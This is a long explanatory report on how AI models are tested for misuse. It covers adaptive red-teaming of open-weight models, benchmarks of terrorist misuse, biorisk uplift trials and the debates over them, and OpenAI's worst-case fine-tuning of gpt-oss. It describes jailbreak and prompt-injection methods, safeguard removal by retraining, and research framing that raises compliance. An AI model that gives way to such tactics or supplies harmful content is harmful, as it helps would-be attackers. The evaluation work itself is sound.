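To compare models, a tester has to give them similar tests and count the failures as well as the successes. The firm Superagent tried this in July 2026 with three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and one closed model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, commissioned the work, and the results appeared in its *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

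Superagent first ran public benchmarks in five areas: refusing harmful requests, continuing to refuse under pressure, ignoring instructions hidden in other material, keeping secrets, and staying faithful to a source. It averaged the results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

In the second stage, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 invented its own attacks on each model, about 12 per area, and changed its approach when an attack failed. The adaptive score is the percentage of attacks the model resisted, averaged over the five areas. The last column of the table covers only the two areas about harmful requests.

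| Model | Benchmark score | Adaptive score | Successful attacks, all areas | Successful attacks, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 | 2 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 | 11 of 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 | 18 of 24 |

Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of Opus on the public benchmarks, but fell 32 and 40 points behind it under adaptive attack. A buyer who relied on the benchmarks would have missed this gap. One likely reason for it is that developers have had years to train their models against the benchmark questions.

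The overall gap is too large to be due to chance. If the attacks were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the attack success rate would be about 4 to 21 per cent for Opus and 30 to 55 per cent for Kimi K2.6. The results for single areas are much less certain. One success in 12 attacks is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to 38 per cent. However, the attacks weren't a random sample, because the agent chose them separately for each model, starting from that model's weak points. Ubicloud calls the adaptive score indicative and warns against treating it as a precise ranking.

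Superagent counted a failure if forbidden content appeared in either a model's answer or the written reasoning that many models now return with it. In one case, Nemotron refused a request in its answer but worked through the forbidden chemistry in its reasoning. Counting both is sensible because some services show the reasoning to users or keep it in logs. But Ubicloud doesn't report how many of the 104 successful attacks succeeded only in the reasoning, so a company that hides the reasoning from its users can't tell how much of the gap applies to it.

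The failures also differed greatly in seriousness. In one test, DeepSeek repeated a false figure for the length of the Great Wall of China that the agent had planted in a source, and this counted as much towards the total as leaking dangerous chemical information. The column for harmful requests is therefore the most relevant one here, and the gap between Opus and the others remains wide there. That gap reflects how readily the models comply with such requests, since the study did not test their knowledge of weapons.

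Ubicloud's commercial interest is mixed. As a cloud company that might host open-weight models, it has little to gain from a finding that they are easy to attack. But the study also recommends guardrails (filters like those that hosting companies use) built for each open-weight model, and suggests that its authors could build them next. A large gap makes that product more attractive.

The study's explanation for the gap should get more scrutiny than the gap itself. Ubicloud suggests that Opus did better mainly because Anthropic puts guardrails around its models, while Superagent tested the open-weight models with few or none. Ubicloud presents this as interpretation, and it may be true, but Superagent's scoring rules gave no credit when a provider blocked a request before it reached the model. If those rules worked as described, they should have removed at least part of the benefit of Anthropic's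 guardrails from the comparison. Opus's training could explain the remaining gap. A test of the open-weight models with guardrails added would have been more informative, but Superagent didn't run one.

Superagent counted an attack as successful only if it worked again on a second run, survived a review aimed at rejecting it as a false alarm, and seemed important enough to report. Ubicloud doesn't state whether a person made any of these decisions. It discloses that Claude Code, a programming tool running on Opus 4.8, helped run the study and write it up. Opus was also one of the four models tested, and it came first. There is no sign that using Claude Code affected the scores, but a different assistant would have been a better choice.

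Outsiders can check the first stage, because it used public benchmarks and Ubicloud lists the number of questions from each. They can't repeat the second stage exactly, because the agent would invent different attacks next time. Ubicloud published only a handful of examples. Publishing the records of all 250 attacks, with the dangerous details removed, would have let readers judge the grading.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

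Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, paid for its own study of terrorist uses of AI, a subject it thought developers and governments were treating as secondary. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of a pilot benchmark in July. The organisation listed 151 possible uses, based on real cases, and tested 26 of them on 27 models. It graded almost 2,500 responses, each to a single question in English with no follow-up.

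The organisation judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help. The models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content, which a careless count of refusals could record as safe behaviour. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other weapons.

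An answer counted as usable only if it went beyond what a web search would easily turn up. The organisation used software to run equivalent searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the answer. This is a better standard than counting every answer on an alarming subject. The organisation calls the difference "uplift", but it compared texts and had no control group.

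The headline figure also depends on which models and questions went into the average. The German broadcaster DW reported it as 32 per cent. Two of the 27 models were versions whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If DW's figure is right and every model received the same number of requests, these two could account for up to seven percentage points of the total, and the share of usable answers from the other 25 could be as low as 27 per cent.

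Wording made an even larger difference. When the organisation made the same technical requests with different stated purposes, the models complied with 17 per cent of requests with an openly harmful purpose and 42 per cent of those presented as research. A benchmark with a different mix of purposes would have produced a different overall rate for the same models. DW's report obscured this result by presenting 42 per cent as an increase from the overall rate of 32 per cent, whereas the organisation had compared it with 17 per cent.

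The ranking of models is less certain than the overall figure. With about 92 responses per model, a score near 33 per cent has a margin of error of roughly ten points. A model can also do well on this measure because it knows too little to give useful answers. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether they refused or answered badly.

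The organisation had no sponsor to please, but alarming results support its advocacy. In the same announcement, it urged developers to treat terrorism as a separate category of risk and offered to help them build its list of misuses into their own tests. The announcement doesn't state who graded the responses or how often graders agreed, and it includes none of the questions or answers. Withholding those is sensible given the subject, but outsiders can't check the figure of one third without them. The organisation could have let a second group of specialists grade a sample in private and published the rate of agreement.

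A larger round of tests followed in October, covering more than 130 models. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject.

One answer is enough to meet the second condition, just as one winning entry is enough in a contest, so the failure rate depends on how many questions the testers ask. Suppose a model gives such an answer to one question in 200. It would fail a test of 100 of these questions 39 per cent of the time and a test of 300 questions 78 per cent of the time. For a subject this serious, a single answer may be reason enough to fail a model. But the share of models that failed (three in five) and the share of responses that were usable (a third) measure different things, so the difference between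 them doesn't show that models got worse.

Superagent and Tech Against Terrorism seem to disagree about open-weight models, perhaps because their methods differed. Superagent found all three open-weight models it tested much easier to attack than Opus, while Tech Against Terrorism reported that the models in its pilot did not divide into open and closed. Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once and accepted the first answer. Superagent's benchmarks worked in much the same way, and on them two of the three open-weight models nearly matched Opus. The wide gap appeared only when the attacker kept trying. The pilot didn't test repeated attempts, so its results can't rule out a similar gap among its models.

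## Does a published test show that a model helps people do harm?

A published test usually doesn't show that a model helps people do harm, because few tests measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. The argument for this comparison became clear in a 2023 dispute over a test in which people used an open-weight model but nobody attempted the task without one.

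### The 2023 hackathon

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked whether publishing the weights of increasingly capable models would help malicious people cause mass death. The researchers, mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, held a hackathon with 17 participants, from non-experts to biology graduate students. Each participant spent one to three hours playing a terrorist who was open about their intentions and trying to work out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic.

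Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side. This Meta model was then the largest with open weights. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. An outside developer had retrained the "Spicy" version to answer anything, for about $200, and Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 more training it on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers that the models mentioned.

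They had to be openly malicious because Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model with perfect safeguards, which would refuse every dangerous request. Llama 2's safeguards were weaker, but they worked when a user announced a plan for mass murder.

Base refused almost every such request, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. The researchers marked the chat logs against a checklist, withheld from the paper, of the information a person would need. No participant found everything, though one came close. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked Spicy for it and got it every time. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers already knew what to ask and could tell a right answer from an invented one.

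Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. Even good safeguards would not prevent this, because anyone can cheaply remove them with further training. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for resulting catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance.

### The missing control group

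The hackathon's comparison of Base and Spicy measured how readily each model answered. The researchers themselves said that Base had the same abilities as Spicy, and that someone who worked hard enough to get round its safeguards could draw them out. To measure uplift, they needed a control group that attempted the same task in the same time with only a search engine. If that group had found as many items on the checklist, Spicy would have given no uplift over ordinary search.

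Within days, 1a3orn, a writer on the LessWrong forum, objected in *Propaganda or Science* that evidence of danger must show both that the model supplies information people can't get almost as easily elsewhere and that a lack of this information is what stops them from doing harm. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. The hackathon tested neither condition. Gopal and colleagues had compiled their checklist from published sources, so experts clearly didn't need a model, and nobody had measured how much a novice could find.

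Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that models make existing information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that ease affects what people attempt. 1a3orn answered with a parody set in a world where web search arrives only in 2020. A worried biologist there could make the same argument about Google, with printed journals in place of the web, and few readers would take it as a reason to outlaw search engines. The argument from ease is incomplete because it applies to every tool that spreads knowledge. But one tool may help far more than another, so how much a model helps has to be measured.

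1a3orn also noticed a change in the paper. Critics had objected that Spicy's extra training on virology papers might explain its answers. A revised version of 1 November 2023 said that this training had made no appreciable difference, but reported no experiment comparing the model with and without the training.

1a3orn also followed up the citations on biological risk in a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and found that all the experimental evidence came from one study. In that study, run earlier by some of the hackathon's researchers, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. Like the hackathon, it had no search-only group. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had also cited the study as evidence that AI would increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism, so counting citations would have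 made the evidence seem stronger than it was.

Some of 1a3orn's claims went too far. Commenters pointed out that the GovAI paper only asked developers to assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back, and explicitly did not call existing models too risky. 1a3orn also suspected that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded many of these groups, wanted research that would support a ban, but the only evidence was the pattern of grants and citations.

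### What the authors conceded and what they defended

One of the hackathon study's authors replied on the forum in a personal capacity and agreed that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The author said the team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that the open-weight models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

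The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that models are useful mainly as cheap expert tutors that can answer the practical questions a newcomer to a laboratory would ask a senior student. The author asked whether the critics would bet that models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who declined the bet should explain why research for harmful ends would be different.

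That is a good challenge, and Llama 2's limited abilities don't answer it. 1a3orn's answer was about open weights. If the danger comes from help with ordinary laboratory problems, closed models provide that help too, because the questions look innocent. Keeping weights closed would then prevent only the help that a closed model's safeguards would block, and neither side had measured how much they would block.

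Jeff Kaufman, a SecureBio colleague of some of the paper's authors, argued in *Public Weights?* (2023) that the paper alternated between two claims: that releasing a model's weights lets other people remove its safeguards, and that models without safeguards already help people find the key information for causing a pandemic. Kaufman thought the hackathon demonstrated the first claim well, but wanted a follow-up with a no-model group to test the second. Kaufman guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17 per cent.

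Kaufman's distinction resolves most of the dispute. The hackathon's conclusion about safeguards was right, as the thousands of modified models now in circulation confirm. The hackathon produced almost no evidence on whether Llama 2 helped novices more than a search engine would have. The forecast about future models may well be correct, but it was based on expectations about AI progress, and the experiment added little support. The author who replied more or less accepted this, adding that a demonstration makes the point clearer to policymakers.

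### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about how much a model helps people do harm can be roughly ranked by how closely it reflects real harm, from quiz scores at the bottom to laboratory work at the top. Higher-ranked evidence costs more to gather, so fewer independent testers can afford it.

Getting a knowledge score, as with the biology benchmark that Agarwal used, requires only a model and a list of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has harder questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model got 43.8 per cent of the test's questions right, while virologists got 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields. But experts wrote those questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

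In expert grading, specialists read a model's free-form answers and judge how accurate, complete and useful they are. This captures much that a quiz leaves out, but it doesn't measure how much difference the answers make to the user. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of plans for chemical attacks and 68 per cent of plans for radiological ones. Yet when the researchers compared people with and without the model, they found what they called material uplift only for radiological attacks.

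To test whether a model helps people plan harm, a researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without it and asks everyone for a written plan. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' average scores is an estimate of uplift in planning. Nobody carries out the plans, so the graders have to guess whether they would work.

Laboratory trials remove some of the guesswork about whether a model helps people do harm. Novices attempt harmless physical tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and the organisers measure whether they succeed. The trials don't test whether someone could get the materials and avoid detection, or would want to do harm in the first place.

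There are no data from real attacks to check any of this against. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common enough for researchers to learn from both successes and failures.

### What controlled studies have found

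The first controlled studies found little evidence that models help people do harm. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a model as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 per cent of the time. The trial used publicly available models from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered the teams.

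OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the same period on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, all of whom could use the internet. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave participants a research version with weaker safeguards, so refusals are less likely to explain the small effect.

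Later studies used better models, and some found large effects.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet only | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Written biology tasks | Small gains, not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Internet only | Laboratory work | Some gain, not significant |
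| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet only | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed with models, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Search engine | Attack plans in four fields | Material uplift in one field |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Plans for biological scenarios | Score of 0.64 with models, 0.37 without |
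| Reflection, 2026 | A small group of novices | Kimi K3 | Plans | No significant difference |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect for novices. Researchers from Scale AI (a data company), SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

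The models often scored higher by themselves than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. Safeguards hindered them little, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information. The study has two weaknesses. Ten participants with no scientific background did all the quiz-style tests, alternating between working with and without models, and a few people found some of the questions online. Neither weakness seems likely to produce a fourfold difference.

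The Amazon study was much larger but set a more demanding standard. Its 527 participants, most with a little relevant coursework, planned imaginary attacks in four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. To count as material, uplift had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10 per cent of the scoring range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to improve a plan they had already written. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore means that the effect failed to meet at least one of these conditions, but the model may still have helped. In the chemical field, for instance, the model improved the non-scientific side of existing plans, but not by enough to count. Amazon added safeguards before release, and when it retested the model, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

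In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 using models and 0.37 without them. The difference was statistically significant, but graders did not judge even the best plans fully workable. Many specialists worry more about trained people than about novices, because a trained person has fewer obstacles for a model to remove.

Better models probably explain some of the change in the table from no effect in 2024 to clear effects by 2026. But the studies also differ in participants, tasks and scoring, and nobody has repeated one design on successive generations of models.

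### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Active Site, a non-profit. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. Without being taught the techniques, they attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus, using a harmless substitute.

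The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked their access to models. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one later.

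That measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without models (6.6 per cent), so the models gave no advantage on this measure.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of people without them, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of people who had got that far was larger in the model group. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people took the steps one after another. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned that analysis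 only after seeing how few people had finished.

The results differ sharply from those of the study by Zhang and colleagues, even though both studies used models from about the same time. This is partly because a chatbot can't easily teach someone to work with their hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Bad advice from the models also contributed to the trial's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a review of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. The models had often given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 were more accurate. If so, the trial may understate how much current models would help a novice. But the evidence of better accuracy comes from expert grading, and only another laboratory trial can show whether people would achieve more with the better advice.

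Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from experience, may also be a weaker barrier than many assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity specialists against relying on it. The trial gives this warning some support. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the three central tasks.

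### Why a null result doesn't show safety

A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because the trial is too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of people to finish without models and 40 per cent with them. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance (its statistical power) of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent.

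Smaller trials are much more likely to miss a real effect. Suppose that 20 per cent of novices can do a task with a search engine and 60 per cent can with a model, which is a very large effect. A trial with five people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 14 per cent of the time. The Los Alamos trial in the table had ten participants in total, so its lack of a significant result is very weak evidence that the model didn't help.

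Small tests can also miss rare successes, and a single success could be enough to cause a disaster. If a model enabled one novice in 100 to complete a dangerous task, no one would succeed in 84 per cent of tests with 17 people, the size of the 2023 hackathon. Even with 77 people, no one would succeed in 46 per cent of tests.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a null result. Before releasing its model Beam, the company had a small number of novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3. Participants did not know which model they were using, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Comparing Beam with an existing open-weight model is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk.

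Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that one outlier affected the results and that they were not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no group working without either model. Comparing two models can show whether one helps more than the other, but not whether either helps at all. If both groups wrote poor plans, that shows only that these few people did badly. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

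A null result can still be informative if the trial is large enough to rule out a large effect. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues makes it unlikely that models from mid-2025 raised novices' success on a typical task by a factor of more than about 2.6. This is evidence against the most alarming claims about those models, but it does not apply to later models, experienced scientists or people with more practice at using AI.

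Such results also go out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February, when newer models were already available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial about every six months and says the main constraint is skilled staff, more than money. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

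### From a test result to expected deaths

Decisions about releasing models depend on how much harm would follow, so people try to turn evidence of this kind into an estimate of risk. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt thought that releasing them would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and put COVID's death toll at about 30 million. The basic calculation multiplies the two:

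0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

An expected number is an average over possible outcomes. In almost every year the models would cause no pandemic, but in about one year in a thousand they would cause one that killed 30 million people. Greenblatt's own total was higher, at around 100,000 deaths a year. That total would require an added chance of about 0.33 percentage points, or an average pandemic that killed 100 million people. Greenblatt stressed that the worst cases account for much of the risk and that the estimate is very uncertain.

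The answer changes in direct proportion to the added chance:

| Added yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 300 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 3,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 30,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 300,000 |

No experiment has established which row is right. The added chance is roughly the number of serious attempts each year multiplied by how much a model raises each attempt's chance of success. Ten attempts a year, each with a chance 0.01 points higher, would give Greenblatt's 0.1. With one attempt a year, the expected toll would be 3,000 instead of 30,000. Uplift trials provide evidence only about the chance of success, and only for parts of the task. They don't measure how many people would try, which Greenblatt names as a major source of uncertainty. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and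 biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet bioattacks remain extremely rare, so a lack of skill is evidently not the only thing that limits them.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. They evidently thought that much of the risk depends on things other than laboratory skill.

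Even if that ratio is right, we can't calculate expected deaths from it without knowing the starting chance. If every such outbreak were as deadly as COVID, doubling a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, while doubling a chance of 1 per cent would add 300,000. The forecasts moved closer together after the participants had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. This may mean that good evidence reduces disagreement, but people also tend to move towards the group's view whether or not it is correct.

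An estimate of deaths doesn't settle whether to release a model either. Greenblatt thought that open-weight models at this level would probably do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers study the larger danger of losing control of AI. But he would not campaign for their release, because the benefits were so uncertain and the estimated death toll so high. Someone who accepted the same estimate of 100,000 deaths but worried less about loss of control could reasonably conclude that release would do more harm than good.

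Developers also have trouble judging real-world risk from test results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", as Transformer reported. Researchers at the University of Virginia are now studying a more tractable part of the problem, which is how closely benchmark scores track what people can do in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

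## How do outside results compare with those of developers and governments?

Outside testers of open-weight models often have no suitable developer test to compare their results with. Paskov and colleagues, writing for RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

Criteria PE1 to PE4 make up what Paskov and colleagues call proportional evaluation, meaning tests that account for the particular risks of open weights. Most existing practice developed around closed models. For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for audits with full access to the weights. It also treats worst-case tests, in which testers modify a model to bring out its most harmful abilities, as necessary before release.

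Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported worst-case tests of retrained versions before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but nobody outside those companies can check them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI staff described their tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which came out with the gpt-oss models in August 2025. They asked how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To find out, they made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

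OpenAI wanted to know whether a modified gpt-oss would reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest.

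The cyber results were similar. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the cyber version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. None of the models, modified or not, could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both fields.

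OpenAI also wanted to assess the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, meaning how much it would add to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, but often by a small margin. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

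Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss but not the three models they compared it with, and they acknowledged that they had therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. This makes their conclusion about gpt-oss more convincing, since modifying the other models too would probably have narrowed its lead. But the study gives little idea of how dangerous those models could become.

The comparison also changed during the work. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and tests with SecureBio put the modified gpt-oss about three to five points ahead. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found both competitive with the modified gpt-oss. This lowered the estimate of the risk gpt-oss would add, though gpt-oss was no less capable. A developer that considers only marginal risk will find its own model more acceptable whenever a competitor releases first. This is one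 way the small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about can accumulate.

A later conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), rewords the conclusion to say that the results led OpenAI's researchers to believe the "net new harm" from release was limited. They may be right, but the study measured test scores, not uplift.

### What METR's review changed

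Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the method, and results from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

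METR made 17 of the 22 and published its own account in October 2025. Seven were about bringing out more of the model's ability and six about additional tests. METR marked six of the 17 as urgent, including requests to:

- recheck a test called ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find the error in a laboratory procedure
- report refusals separately from failures of ability
- state what resources the imagined attacker would have
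- explain what would make a model count as High

OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have changed the verdict. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had in fact overestimated models' performance. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version, and every one scored below the median expert's 42 per cent.

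OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counts eight and says OpenAI only partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI had published expert scores for individual tests but not how many of those scores a model would have to beat to be rated High. It described its decision as a holistic process that also takes account of threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 or worse, but they can't check whether either model is below High.

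METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether OpenAI should release the model. METR also didn't consider what might happen if a group with more resources, such as a biology start-up, retrained gpt-oss for its own purposes and published the new weights.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, but it says its conclusions did not change. An outsider like Agarwal, with no such agreement, can publish without anyone's approval but can't ask a company to correct a test before release.

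### How governments measure the gap

The most useful official figures on open-weight models in 2026 are estimates of how far these models trail closed ones. AISI estimates this gap by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model that performs about as well, and counting the months between their release dates.

In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

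AISI is less confident in the larger gap because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

A gap in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, because a model that is only a few months behind may be much weaker if closed models improve quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a known flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, scored 57.2 per cent.

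The gap also depends on the subject. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the gap about six months. Raschka's more recent estimate of three months uses a different general index and a different pair of models, so it doesn't contradict either official figure.

### Where official and outside results seem to disagree

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was somewhere between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that requires a model to rewrite programs in another language. The public tests were kinder to GLM-5.2:

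| Test | Availability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% |

Training on public questions may explain part of this pattern, and both models already score near the maximum on the science test. Outsiders mostly rely on public tests, so they are more likely to miss a gap between models. That could be one reason the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models, while CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest ones at cyber tasks. CAISI also had access to Mythos Preview, which most outsiders couldn't test.

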